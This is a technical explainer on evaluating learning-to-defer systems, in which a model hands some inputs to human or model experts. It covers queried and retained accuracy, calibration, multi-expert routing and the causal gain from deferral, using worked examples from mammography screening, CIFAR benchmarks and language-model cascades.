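# Judging an AI system's deferral decisions by the accuracy of the experts it queries

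## What a deferral system does and what a well-calibrated boundary means

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model answers some inputs itself and passes the rest to an expert. The expert may be a doctor, a content moderator, or a larger and more expensive model. Researchers call training such systems *learning to defer*. Deferral is useful when a model can do part of a job but not all of it, and expert time is scarce.

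One common way to check whether a deferral system hands over the right cases is queried accuracy, which is how often the experts were right on the cases they received. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) reports this number for each of its experts and treats it as a measure of routing quality. Queried accuracy is easy to compute, but it can be high even when the model would have got the same cases right on its own. How well it measures routing quality depends on what "the right cases" are, so they have to be defined first.

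### The parts of the system

In breast screening, for example, researchers on a Dutch project built a model that estimates the probability of malignancy for each mammogram and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty was low, the model's decision on whether to recall the woman was used alone; otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, the researchers tested this on 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women.

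The *model* here is the software that scores the scan, and the *expert* is the pair of radiologists, who can also be wrong. The *router* chooses which of them answers. It must choose before any radiologist has looked at the scan, so it uses only the scan and the model's output. The *query cost* is the cost of one consultation, measured in the same units as an error. A query cost of 0.05 means that the clinic would accept up to 20 consultations to prevent one wrong answer.

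The *deferral boundary* separates the inputs a system keeps from those it defers. Clinics can draw it in different places. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates a scheme in which the software keeps only the scans it confidently classes as normal and sends both suspicious and doubtful scans to the radiologist. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the exams. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and the share of women recalled rose by nearly as much.

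In most systems the boundary is a cutoff on a score. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2025) describes the usual design, in which a function gives each input a score that is higher where the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and the system defers every input that scores above the cutoff. The developer can choose the cutoff that gives the best accuracy on validation data. If the staff can handle only a limited number of cases, the developer can instead set the cutoff at the percentile of the score that produces the desired workload.

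### When to defer

The modern rule descends from C. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns a classifier that may decline to answer. If every refusal carries the same penalty c, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c sure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the actual errors of whoever takes over, and called the result learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the optimal rule for any number of classes, along with a training loss whose minimum reproduces it.

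Madras and colleagues explain the change with a skin-cancer example. A model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so under Chow's scheme it should pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The Dutch mammography router uses only the model's uncertainty, which is the right criterion if radiologists are equally accurate on every scan. If their accuracy varies, the router needs to take that into account too.

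The full comparison is between two expected costs. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a consultation as c. For an input x, keeping the case costs 1 − P(model right | x) on average. Deferring it costs 1 − P(expert right | x) + c. Deferring is therefore at least as cheap when

P(expert right | x) − P(model right | x) ≥ c.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state this rule for a model that is already fixed, as it normally is for an evaluator. They use expected loss instead of the chance of error, so their version also covers settings where a missed cancer counts for more than a needless recall. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same logic to numerical predictions. With squared error as the loss, a query is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee.

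If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan and the expert has an 80% chance, the expert's advantage is 0.10. The system should defer at a query cost of 0.05 and keep the case at a query cost of 0.15. Sending a hundred such scans to the expert prevents ten errors on average, while the total query cost is equivalent to five errors at the lower rate and fifteen at the higher.

Whether a system should defer depends on the model's accuracy and the cost of the query as well as the expert's accuracy. An expert who is right 55% of the time is worth querying at low cost on inputs where the model is right 40% of the time, but even a free query to an expert who is right 95% of the time isn't worthwhile where the model is right 96% of the time.

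Some details matter in practice:

- P(expert right | x) is the expert's success rate over all inputs that look like x to the router. A radiologist may have the patient's history to hand. That raises the probability, although the history is not part of x.
- With several experts, subtract each one's fee from their chance of being right and take the best. A junior doctor who is right 78% of the time at a cost of 0.02 nets 0.76, and beats a consultant who is right 85% of the time at a cost of 0.12. If the model stands at 0.70, the case goes to the junior doctor.
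- On exact ties both choices cost the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives ties to the expert, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) leaves them with the model.
- The boundary moves when the expert changes. If the 80% in the example slips to 72%, a system with a query cost of 0.05 should stop deferring that kind of scan, even though neither the model nor the scans have changed.
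- Published costs are not always on the scale used here. Dang and colleagues add a fee β to the expert's error and divide the total by 1 + β, while a model error still counts as 1. Under their formula the expert needs an advantage of only β × P(model right | x). For a model at 70% and a fee of 0.15, that is 0.105.

A boundary is well placed when the system defers exactly the inputs that satisfy the inequality. The inequality also helps interpret a threshold that a developer has set by workload. If the router's score is the true advantage, and the radiologists only have time for cases that score above 0.12, then the clinic is acting as though a consultation is worthwhile only when it prevents more than 0.12 errors on average, whatever the clinic actually pays for it.

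### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People also call a well-placed boundary "well calibrated", and this invites confusion, because in most of machine learning calibration is a property of probabilities. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives the standard definition: a confidence score is calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. When a router gives the expert an 80% chance on each of a thousand inputs, the expert should get about 800 of them right. An evaluator can test that by counting, whereas testing the boundary takes a comparison of expert and model near the line. (Theory papers have a third use, in which "calibration" describes how well a training loss stands in for the real objective.)

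A router can make the correct deferral decision from inaccurate probability estimates. Suppose it estimates that the expert has a 90% chance of being right and the model 60%, while the true figures are 70% and 65%. If querying the expert carries no penalty, the router correctly defers, because it only needs to rank the expert and the model correctly. If each query carries a penalty of 0.10, the router still defers because it estimates an advantage of 0.30, but the true advantage is only 0.05, so the model should have handled the case.

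A router's predictions can also be perfectly calibrated while its deferral decisions are suboptimal. For example, a model might be right 75% of the time on every input, while the expert is right 95% of the time on one half of the inputs and 65% on the other. A router that cannot tell the halves apart predicts 80% for the expert everywhere. This prediction is perfectly calibrated because the expert is right on 80% of all inputs. If queries are free, the router defers every input and the system scores 80%. A router that could separate the halves would defer only the first and score 85%.

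The method of Mozannar and Sontag is a well-known published case of the first kind. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that it is not calibrated with respect to expert correctness, although its training loss leads to the optimal rule. In Mozannar and Sontag's formulation, the network has one output for each class and one for "defer", and the outputs sum to one. At the optimum, the "defer" output equals e/(1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right, and the output for the best class equals m/(1 + e), where m is that class's probability. If the expert has an 80% chance of being right and the best class has a probability of 70%, the outputs are about 0.44 and 0.39. Neither is a sensible estimate of accuracy, but they have the same denominator, so their order is correct, and so is the free-query decision.

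Dividing the "defer" output by one minus itself undoes the distortion, turning 0.44 back into 0.80. But real networks are never exactly at the optimum, and if the output drifts up to 0.60, the same formula gives the expert a 150% chance of being right. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, call this defect unbounded estimates and sought a method of the same family with both the right optimum and valid probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick's own remedy, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class and for the expert, produced calibrated probabilities without reducing accuracy.

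A router that applies the inequality to its own estimates still depends on good probabilities, especially when queries have a price. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's older rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its input probabilities contain errors. However, calibrated probabilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for a well-placed boundary, so an evaluator has to check the two separately.

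### Four rates and how they fit together

The optimal rule applies to single inputs, and nobody observes the probabilities in it. What an evaluator has is a log of cases and outcomes, which yields four rates:

- the deferral rate d, the share of all inputs that went to an expert (papers often give coverage instead, which is 1 − d);
- queried accuracy Q, the share of those deferred inputs on which the expert was right;
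- retained accuracy R, the share of the kept inputs on which the model was right;
- overall accuracy A, the share of all inputs on which the final answer was right, whoever gave it.

Any three of them fix the fourth, as long as the expert's answer is final on every deferred case. Palomba and colleagues write the outcome of a single case as T = G·T(1) + (1 − G)·T(0). Here G is 1 if the system deferred the case and 0 if it kept it, T(1) is 1 if the expert is right, and T(0) is 1 if the model is right. Now average over n cases. The first term picks out the dn deferred cases and counts the expert's correct answers among them, of which there are dn × Q. The second does the same for the model on the (1 − d)n cases it kept. Dividing by n gives

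A = (1 − d)R + dQ.

Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 mammograms through its system. The model keeps 700 and classifies 665 of them correctly, so R is 95%. Radiologists read the other 300 and get 270 right, so Q is 90%. The kept scans contribute 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and the deferred ones 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, for an overall accuracy of 93.5%. Because the system defers 30% of scans, raising Q by ten points raises overall accuracy by three points.

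The identity also provides a quick check on published results. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that each carry about fifty labels from crowd workers, and simulated an expert by drawing from those labels. Their best system classified 51.67% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of them, while the expert was right on 93.18% of the rest. The formula gives 96.29%, which matches the overall accuracy they report. For the confidence-based method they compared against, it gives 95.03% where they report 95.09%, presumably because each figure is an average over ten random splits of the data, and multiplying averages doesn't give exactly the average of the products. A gap of several points would need another explanation, such as an accuracy averaged over the wrong set of inputs.

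Overall accuracy leaves out the cost of queries. With that included, the average cost per input is (1 − A) + cd. At a query cost of 0.05, the clinic's system has an average cost of 0.065 + 0.015 = 0.08, the same as a model that read all 1,000 scans alone and got 920 right. The model already got 665 right among the scans it kept, so it would need to get 255 of the 300 deferred scans right to reach 920. If it would have got more than 255 right, deferring those scans raised the clinic's average cost. None of the four rates includes the number of deferred scans the model would have got right.

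## Measuring queried accuracy and what it shows that overall accuracy hides

An evaluator can work out all four rates from a log with one row per input. Each row needs:

- the input, with any group it belongs to (the type of scan, for instance);
- who answered, and which expert it was if the system deferred;
- which experts were available at the time;
- the final answer and the reference answer;
- the model's own answer, even where an expert's answer replaced it;
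- the router's score, the cutoff and the query cost;
- whether the router made a random choice, as some routers do now and then to learn about their experts.

The model's own answer on a deferred input is easy to leave out of the records because nobody acts on it. But it takes little space to store, and without it nobody can tell later whether asking the expert helped. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* points out that if the true outcome is eventually known for every input, the model's error is known even where an expert answered, but the errors of experts who weren't asked generally are not. Recording experts' availability also matters, because an expert with few queries may have been off duty or may be someone the router avoids.

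### Per expert and pooled

If the system sent n_j inputs to expert j, and the expert got r_j of them right, that expert's queried accuracy is

Q_j = r_j / n_j.

For the pooled figure, add up the right answers of all experts and divide by the total number of queries. Papers often give only the share d_j of all inputs that went to each expert. In that case the pooled figure is

Q = (d_1 Q_1 + d_2 Q_2 + …) / (d_1 + d_2 + …).

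Suppose the clinic from the earlier example sent 240 of its 300 deferred scans to reader A, who got 222 right, and 60 to reader B, who got 48 right. Their queried accuracies are 92.5% and 80%. The pooled accuracy is 270 out of 300, or 90%, while the unweighted average of the two rates is 86.25%. If the clinic splits the scans evenly next month and both readers keep their rates, the pooled accuracy drops to 86.25% even though neither reader has got worse. This is a good reason to publish each reader's rate as well.

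Queried accuracy is often computed from few cases. Its standard error is roughly the square root of Q(1 − Q)/n, which is 1.7 percentage points for reader A and 5.2 for reader B, so a 95% interval for reader B extends about ten points either way. If an expert gets no queries, queried accuracy is undefined. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports the opposite problem, in which small changes to the cutoff sometimes made a system defer every image, leaving no kept images on which to measure the model.

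### Same overall accuracy, different routing

Mozannar and Sontag gave an early example of what overall accuracy can miss. They ran a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a simulated expert who is right 94% of the time on ten of the classes and guesses at random on the other ninety.

The paper compares two ways of building the system. Its own method trains one network both to classify and to defer. The older confidence method trains a classifier without regard to the expert, trains another network to predict when the expert is right, and defers when the expert seems more likely to be right than the classifier.

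| | Joint training | Confidence method |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.67% | 78.48% |
| Deferral rate | 10.81% | 0.83% |
| Queried accuracy | 47.36% | 18.07% |
| Retained accuracy | 82.35% | 78.99% |

The jointly trained system and the confidence method differ in overall accuracy by 19 images out of 10,000. But the expert got 512 of the 1,081 images sent by the jointly trained system right, compared with 15 of the 83 sent by the confidence method.

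Because the expert's skill is known here, queried accuracy also shows what kind of images each router sent. If a share s of the deferred images came from the ten classes the expert knows, the expert's expected accuracy on the deferred images is 0.94s + 0.01(1 − s). For the jointly trained system, this makes s about 50%, or about 540 of the 1,000 test images in those classes. It therefore deferred more than half of the images the expert could help with, along with about as many on which the expert could only guess. For the confidence method, s is about 18%, or 15 images, so in practice the model is working alone.

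The 18.07% comes from only 83 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 28%, which is still well below 47%. The overall scores are less certain. Putting the jointly trained system's other three rates into the identity gives an overall accuracy of 78.57%, so the reported 78.67% could be a misprint. If 78.57% is right, the system's lead shrinks to nine images.

These results don't make the jointly trained system the better one to deploy. It gained at most 0.19 points of accuracy for about ten extra queries per hundred images, so if each query counts as more than about 0.02 of a classification error, the confidence method has the lower total loss. An ordinary classifier that Mozannar and Sontag trained on the same data, with no expert, scored 79.28%, more than either system. Queried accuracy shows that the jointly trained system was much better at identifying images the expert could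 classify, which overall accuracy hides, but it doesn't show that the extra queries were worthwhile.

### What to report with it

To judge whether a queried accuracy of 47% is poor or one of 86% is good, the reader needs to know how often the expert is right on all inputs. A router that chose inputs at random would, on average, get that same rate.

Soen and colleagues compared trained routers with random routing. In one test, a model was right on 67.14% of photographs without dogs, and an expert who specialised in dogs was right on 38.27%. Deferring a random quarter of the photographs to the expert gave an overall accuracy of 59.92%, a quarter of the way from the model's accuracy to the expert's. Estimate-Diff01, one of the trained routers, scored 63.08% at the same deferral rate.

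For the CIFAR-100 expert, the accuracy on all images follows from the set-up. With 90 known classes, for example, it is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 84.7%. Mozannar and Sontag varied the number of known classes, so their queried accuracies can be set against this baseline:

| Classes the expert knows | Expert on all images | Queried accuracy, joint training | Queried accuracy, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
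| 10 | 10.3% | 47.36% | 18.07% |
| 50 | 47.5% | 76.06% | 64.40% |
| 90 | 84.7% | 91.16% | 85.70% |

The 85.70% in the bottom row is only one percentage point better than sending images at random, while the 47.36% in the top row is more than four times the random rate.

A queried accuracy below the expert's overall accuracy isn't necessarily a fault. In the CIFAR-10H test from the previous section, the simulated annotator was right on 95.22% of all images but only 93.18% of those that Mozannar and Sontag's best system deferred. The system as a whole reached 96.29%, more than the annotator alone. The annotator probably did worse on the deferred images because photographs that confuse the model are often hard for people too, so a sensible router sends the expert a harder than average set. The gap between an expert's queried accuracy and accuracy on all inputs reflects both how well the router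 matches inputs to the expert's strengths and how hard the deferred inputs are.

Retained accuracy should be reported alongside queried accuracy because a developer can raise queried accuracy in ways that lower retained accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's training loss has a setting that, when lowered, puts less weight on the classifier learning examples the expert already gets right. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an expert who is perfect on three of them. Lowering the setting from 1 to 0.5 raised queried accuracy from 73.66% to 92.65%, but overall accuracy rose only from 91.47% to 91.94%. The system deferred more readily when the expert was likely to be right, and it became less accurate on the images it kept.

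Queried accuracy alone can also miss an improvement in the model. In their chest X-ray tests, more training data made a negligible difference to the expert's accuracy on deferred images, but the model got significantly better on the images it kept.

Both rates depend on how much the system defers. When Mozannar and Sontag cut the CIFAR-10 training set to 1,000 images, with an expert who knew five classes, their classifier was right on 62.84% of the images it kept, and the confidence method's classifier on 50.31%. But their classifier kept about 26% of the images and the confidence method's kept 69%, so the two faced quite different tasks. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* instead plots retained accuracy over a range of deferral rates. Two learned systems at first deferred images they would have got wrong, then deteriorated at deferral rates of around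 15% and 40%, so a single point on those curves could have made either system look good or bad.

Published results often omit some of these numbers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) pairs overall accuracy with deferral ratios. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports combined accuracy at fixed deferral rates, with another language model, Gemma 4 31B-it, as the expert. The small model alone was right on 92.69% of the test prompts and Gemma on 87.52%. Combined accuracy rose to 93.35% when Gemma answered the tenth of prompts on which the small model was least confident, but fell to 87.68% when Gemma answered the least confident half. Sending Gemma a random half would have given about 90.1%.

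Those numbers only set limits on queried and retained accuracy, because both are unknowns in the identity. If the small model made no mistakes on the half it kept, Gemma was right on 75.4% of the other half. Each percentage point of error on the kept half would raise that figure by one point. Gemma probably struggled with the same prompts as the small model, but readers have to infer this from the totals because the table has no columns for queried and retained accuracy.

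It also helps to define "classifier accuracy", because papers use the term differently. In Mozannar and Sontag's tables, it means accuracy on the inputs the model kept. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, it means accuracy on all inputs, as if the system never deferred. That paper's method has a classifier accuracy of 94.1% and an overall accuracy of 93.4%. The identity requires accuracy on the kept inputs, so the 94.1% can't be used in it, but it does suggest that this system would have done slightly better without deferring.

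### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, a router has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Dang and colleagues report queried accuracy to assess that choice. An expert's queried accuracy covers only the rounds in which the router chose that expert, so it "measures routing quality rather than unconditional expert quality", as they write in a revised version of their paper.

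One of their synthetic tests illustrates the distinction clearly because the best routing is known in advance. The inputs come from six clusters, one for each class. The researchers flip some of the labels in certain clusters, at rates that start at 30% and then drift. Expert 1 knows the labels in clusters 1 and 2, including which ones have been flipped, and guesses elsewhere. Expert 2 does the same for clusters 3 and 4, and expert 3 guesses everywhere. Over all inputs, the experts are right 45.55%, 45.58% and 16.66% of the time. The first two figures are close to the 44.4% (2/6 + 4/6 × 1/6) expected from someone who knows two of six equal clusters and guesses on the rest.

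The best router sends clusters 1 and 2 to expert 1 and clusters 3 and 4 to expert 2, answers the rest itself and never asks expert 3. Experts 1 and 2 would then be right on every query, although each is right on less than half of all inputs. If the router swapped the two experts, each would be right on only one query in six. The experts' skills and the deferral rate would not change, so the drop in queried accuracy would come only from the choice of expert.

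Now suppose the router always picks the right expert but sends only half of the inputs in clusters 1 to 4, and lets the model answer the other half. Queried accuracy is still 100%, because it measures how well the router chooses among experts, not whether it defers often enough. The model can't predict which labels have flipped, so at the initial noise rate it is right on at most 70% of the inputs the router should have deferred. Those make up a third of all inputs, so overall accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, assuming the model makes no other mistakes.

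### What the CIFAR10H table implies

Dang and colleagues also ran a test with human labels, which shows the opposite problem. They divided the CIFAR-10H annotations into three groups, treated each group as an expert, and added errors so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The inputs were 200,000 photographs with added visual noise, which made the model less accurate and the experts more useful. Over all inputs, the experts were right 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2% of the time. The researchers' baseline picks an available expert at random whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.5.

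In the table below, the deferral rate and the two rows under it are calculated from the paper's other figures, which are averages over five runs.

| | Learned policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.19% | 61.45% |
| Average cost per input | 0.3953 | 0.4133 |
| Queried accuracy, expert 1 | 72.53% | 42.28% |
| Queried accuracy, expert 2 | 79.67% | 34.54% |
| Queried accuracy, expert 3 | 57.64% | 42.91% |
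| Share of inputs sent to expert 1 | 32.33% | 18.43% |
| Share of inputs sent to expert 2 | 22.66% | 18.50% |
| Share of inputs sent to expert 3 | 39.81% | 18.47% |
| Deferral rate | 94.8% | 55.4% |
| Pooled queried accuracy | 68.0% | 39.9% |
| Implied retained accuracy | 14.3% | 88.2% |

The queried accuracies are good evidence that the learned policy matches images to experts. All three experts are much more accurate on the images it sends them than on images in general, and the baseline's random choices produce no such gain. Dang and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

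The deferral rate is harder to defend. The learned policy defers on 94.8% of inputs, and the model does poorly on the 5.2% it keeps. In the identity, multiplying each expert's share of inputs by that expert's queried accuracy and adding the results gives correct expert answers on 64.45% of all inputs. Overall accuracy is 65.19%, so the model's own answers contribute only 0.74 points, which means it is right on about 14% of the inputs it keeps. For the baseline, the same calculation leaves 39.3 points from the 44.6% of inputs it keeps, an accuracy of about 88%.

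This calculation assumes that "mean accuracy" in the paper covers all inputs and that the deferral ratios are shares of all inputs. The reported costs support both assumptions. In this experiment, a query costs 0.05 on top of any error, without the rescaling the researchers use elsewhere. The learned policy's average cost should be 1 − 0.6519 + 0.05 × 0.948 = 0.3955, and they report 0.3953. For the baseline, the same formula gives 0.4132, and they report 0.4133.

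The 14% is a rough figure. The cost check doesn't involve queried accuracy, and the model kept so few inputs that small discrepancies from multiplying five-run averages can change the figure a lot. If the true pooled queried accuracy were 65.5% instead of 68.0%, the learned policy's retained accuracy would be 60%. A shift of the same size would move the baseline's 88% by only about three points. Counts of right and wrong answers for each run would give an exact figure.

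Deliberate randomness may be part of the explanation. The algorithm sometimes picks an action at random to find out how well it works. In the synthetic and news-article experiments, it did so in round t with probability 10/√t, capped at one half. If the image experiment followed the same schedule for 200,000 rounds, about 4.4% of its choices were random. Ten of the thirteen possible actions are class labels, so about 3.4% of all inputs would have received a random label, which is right one time in ten. These inputs would make up about two thirds of those the model "kept", and the policy would have deferred about 98% of the time in the non-random rounds.

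The two classifiers may also differ in quality. The learned policy receives feedback only on whether its chosen action was right, so a network that nearly always defers gets little training in classification. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* reports a similar pattern in several other training methods. They deferred too much because their own classifiers had deteriorated, and one ended up deferring everything.

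But randomness can't explain all of the deferrals. Dogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and none of the three experts has dogs on its list of known classes. Even if every image the policy kept had been a dog, the policy would still have sent nearly half of the dogs to experts with no special knowledge of them.

The learned policy still scores higher than the baseline on the paper's own measure, because the query cost is low. It makes about 39 more queries per hundred images and gains 3.7 points of accuracy, so it would lose its advantage at a query cost of about 0.095. But a system may have done better by keeping the images on which the baseline's classifier was confident and sending the rest to experts. If those experts were right 68% of the time, as they were under the learned policy, overall accuracy would be 0.446 × 0.882 + 0.554 × 0.680, or about 77%. This estimate is optimistic, because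 images that leave a classifier unsure are probably also harder to match to an expert. Still, it is almost 12 points above the learned policy's accuracy, with far fewer queries. The high queried accuracies in this experiment are evidence that the policy had learned which experts to query, but they don't show that it could tell when a query was needed.

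## Comparing the expert with the model on the same deferred cases

To find out whether deferring helped, an evaluator has to compare the experts' accuracy on the deferred inputs with the model's accuracy on the same inputs. If the log doesn't include the model's answers, the evaluator can rerun the same version of the model on those inputs.

### The two-by-two table

Each deferred case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the expert was right and whether the model would have been. The table gives counts for two invented systems, A and B, that each deferred 100 cases.

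| | Model would have been right | Model would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | A: 80, B: 10 | A: 8, B: 50 |
| Expert wrong | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 7, B: 35 |

System A's expert was right on 80 + 8 = 88 cases, and its model would have been right on 80 + 5 = 85. Queried accuracy is 88%, but consulting the expert gained only three correct answers. System B's expert was right on 60 cases, and its model would have been right on 15, so consulting the expert gained 45. B's deferrals are far more useful, although its queried accuracy is 28 points lower.

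The cases that both get right count equally towards both accuracies, so they cancel. The average gain on deferred cases is therefore

G = (cases only the expert got right − cases only the model got right) / deferred cases.

In system A, 87 of the 100 queries changed no outcome. On 80 of them the model already had the right answer, and on the other 7 both the model and the expert were wrong. At a query cost of 0.05, 100 queries are equivalent to five errors. System A's queries prevent only three errors, so the model should have answered those cases itself, taken as a group. System B's queries prevent 45 errors, a net gain of 40 after subtracting the query cost.

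G depends only on the cases where exactly one of the expert and the model was right, so it can be very uncertain even when queried accuracy looks precise. If such cases make up a share s of n deferred cases, the standard error of G is the square root of (s − G²)/n. For system A, s is 13%, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −4 to +10 points. For system B, the interval runs from 33 to 57 points. With system A's mix of cases, the interval for a three-point gain would exclude zero only after about 550 deferrals.

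### The gain as a causal effect

Palomba and colleagues treat deferral as an intervention, like a drug in a trial, and analyse it with the potential outcomes framework from causal inference. Each case has two potential outcomes: T(1), which is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if the expert is wrong, and T(0), which is defined the same way for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0), which is +1 when only the expert is right, −1 when only the model is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong.

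A model can usually still answer an input it has deferred, with little computation and no side effects, which makes both the model's and the expert's outcomes available for every deferred case. In most causal studies one of the two outcomes is missing, because a patient, for example, either took the drug or didn't. Averaging the effects of deferral over the deferred cases gives G, which Palomba and colleagues call the average treatment effect on the deferred. G doesn't measure the effect of deferral on kept cases, where the expert's answers are usually missing. If an auditor can't get the model's answers on deferred cases either, Palomba and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect only at the cutoff.

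Most papers instead report how much more accurate the whole system is than its model. Palomba and colleagues prove that this difference equals the deferral rate times G. Let n be the number of inputs, A the system's overall accuracy and M the model's accuracy if it answered everything. Then

n × A = (model's right answers on kept cases) + (expert's right answers on deferred cases)

n × M = (model's right answers on kept cases) + (model's right answers on deferred cases).

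Subtracting the second line from the first removes the kept cases, because the same model answers them either way. What remains is the sum of the effects over the deferred cases, which is G times their number, dn. Dividing by n gives

A − M = d × G.

In any sample, the system's improvement over the model alone exactly equals the share of cases deferred times the expert's gain in accuracy on those cases. The clinic deferred 300 of 1,000 mammograms, and the radiologists got 270 of them right. If the model would have got 240 right, the gain on deferred scans is ten percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.3 × 10, or three points, from 90.5% for the model alone to 93.5% for the system. A system that deferred only 50 scans with a gain of 60 points would improve overall accuracy by the same three points with a sixth of the queries.

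A reader can rearrange the equation to G = (A − M)/d and calculate G from the system's overall accuracy (A), its model's accuracy on all inputs (M) and the deferral rate (d), without seeing the individual cases.

### Gains on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues measured the gain for seven deferral systems on five datasets: simulated data, the CIFAR-10H photographs, galaxy images, short texts that may contain hate speech, and chest X-rays. One system defers based only on the model's uncertainty, and the other six also take the expert into account. They trained each system on 70% of the data, used another 10% to set cutoffs for coverages from 10% to 90%, and measured the gains on the remaining 20%. Because they ran hundreds of significance tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.000075.

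On CIFAR-10H, the gain of the most accurate system rises from about 1.9 points when it defers every image to 26.5 points when it defers a tenth of them (1.8 and 27.7 in the paper's detailed table). A high gain on a few cases can still add less to overall accuracy than a moderate gain on many. In the detailed table, this system's overall accuracy is 96.5% when it defers a tenth of the images and 97.8% when it defers a fifth, although the gain per deferred image is lower at a fifth.

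The galaxy images show that deferral can also do harm. The expert is one of about thirty annotators, drawn at random for each image, and is right on 74.3% of images, while the models are right on about 84%. For the best system, the gain is negative at coverages below 70%. At coverages of 80% and 90% it is positive, at 6.8 and 9.6 points, but not significantly different from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation here, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. The test set has only about 2,000 images, and the gain at those two coverages is estimated from roughly 200 to 400 of them.

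An evaluator can also average the effects within a group of people. For the best X-ray system, the gain for male patients is significant whenever the system defers 60% of scans or fewer, and it peaks at 26.2 points when the system defers 20%. For female patients, the gain peaks at 14.5 points and is never significant. The researchers infer that deferral benefits men but not women, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. At a deferral rate of 40%, the gains are nearly the same, 15.5 points for men and 14.0 for women, but only the gain for men is significant. At 20%, the gains differ by 12 points, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 7 points for this difference, so it could be due to chance. To show that deferral helps one group less than another, an evaluator has to test the difference between the two gains.

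### When few cases need the expert

A router can improve overall accuracy only by deferring cases that the expert would get right and the model would get wrong. For any router, A − M cannot exceed these cases' share of all inputs.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* reports a low limit on how much deferral could improve accuracy. The small model reads reports of randomised trials and answers whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Gemma, the expert, is larger but had no training on this task. Of 1,218 test prompts, Gemma alone was right on 37 and the small model alone was right on 100. Their overall accuracies imply that both were right on 1,029 and both wrong on 52. Even a perfect router could therefore add only 37 correct answers, raising accuracy from the small model's 92.69% to 95.73%.

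Deferring the tenth of prompts on which the small model was least confident added eight correct answers, a gain of 6.6 points on those prompts. Deferring a fifth lost twelve correct answers, and the paper gives enough detail to reconstruct why. The small model made 25 errors on the 975 prompts it kept, so its other 64 errors were among the 243 it deferred. It would have been right on 73.7% of those. Gemma, the expert, was right on only 68.7%, even though the router had successfully picked out prompts that were hard for the small model.

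The paper also tried a rule learned from validation data and detected no difference between it and deferring by confidence. Gemma helps on so few prompts that there is little data for learning such a rule, and the released model never defers.

Dylan Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for this problem. He studied cascades, in which a cheap language model answers first and passes the query to a more expensive one if its confidence is low. His formula uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. With two models, the average advantage of deferring by confidence over deferring at random, taken over all deferral rates, is

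m(1 − m)(AUROC for the model − ½) − e(1 − e)(AUROC for the expert − ½).

Here m and e are the accuracies of the model and the expert on all inputs. Both AUROCs use the model's confidence score, but the second measures how well that score predicts whether the *expert* will be right.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the expert is right 85% of the time, and the confidence score predicts the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.8. If the score doesn't predict the expert's errors at all, deferring by confidence beats random deferral by 4.8 points on average. If it predicts the expert's errors as well as the model's, the advantage falls to one point. The score is equally good at finding the model's errors in both scenarios, but in the second the expert would also make many of those errors.

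The trial-reading result does not hold for every pair of models. In Bouchard's own tests on five benchmarks, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. *LLM Router* (2026) measured how often at least one model in a pool was right and at least one was wrong. This happened on 35% of questions in one pool, 62% in another and 86% in a third. These figures overstate the room for improvement because they include questions that the best single model already gets right.

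Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, directly measured the room for improvement over the best single model, using three language models and 500 competition-style mathematics problems, with 30 answers per model and problem. The best single model was right 96.13% of the time. Choosing the model with the highest success rate on each problem would raise that to 97.40%, a gain of 1.27 percentage points.

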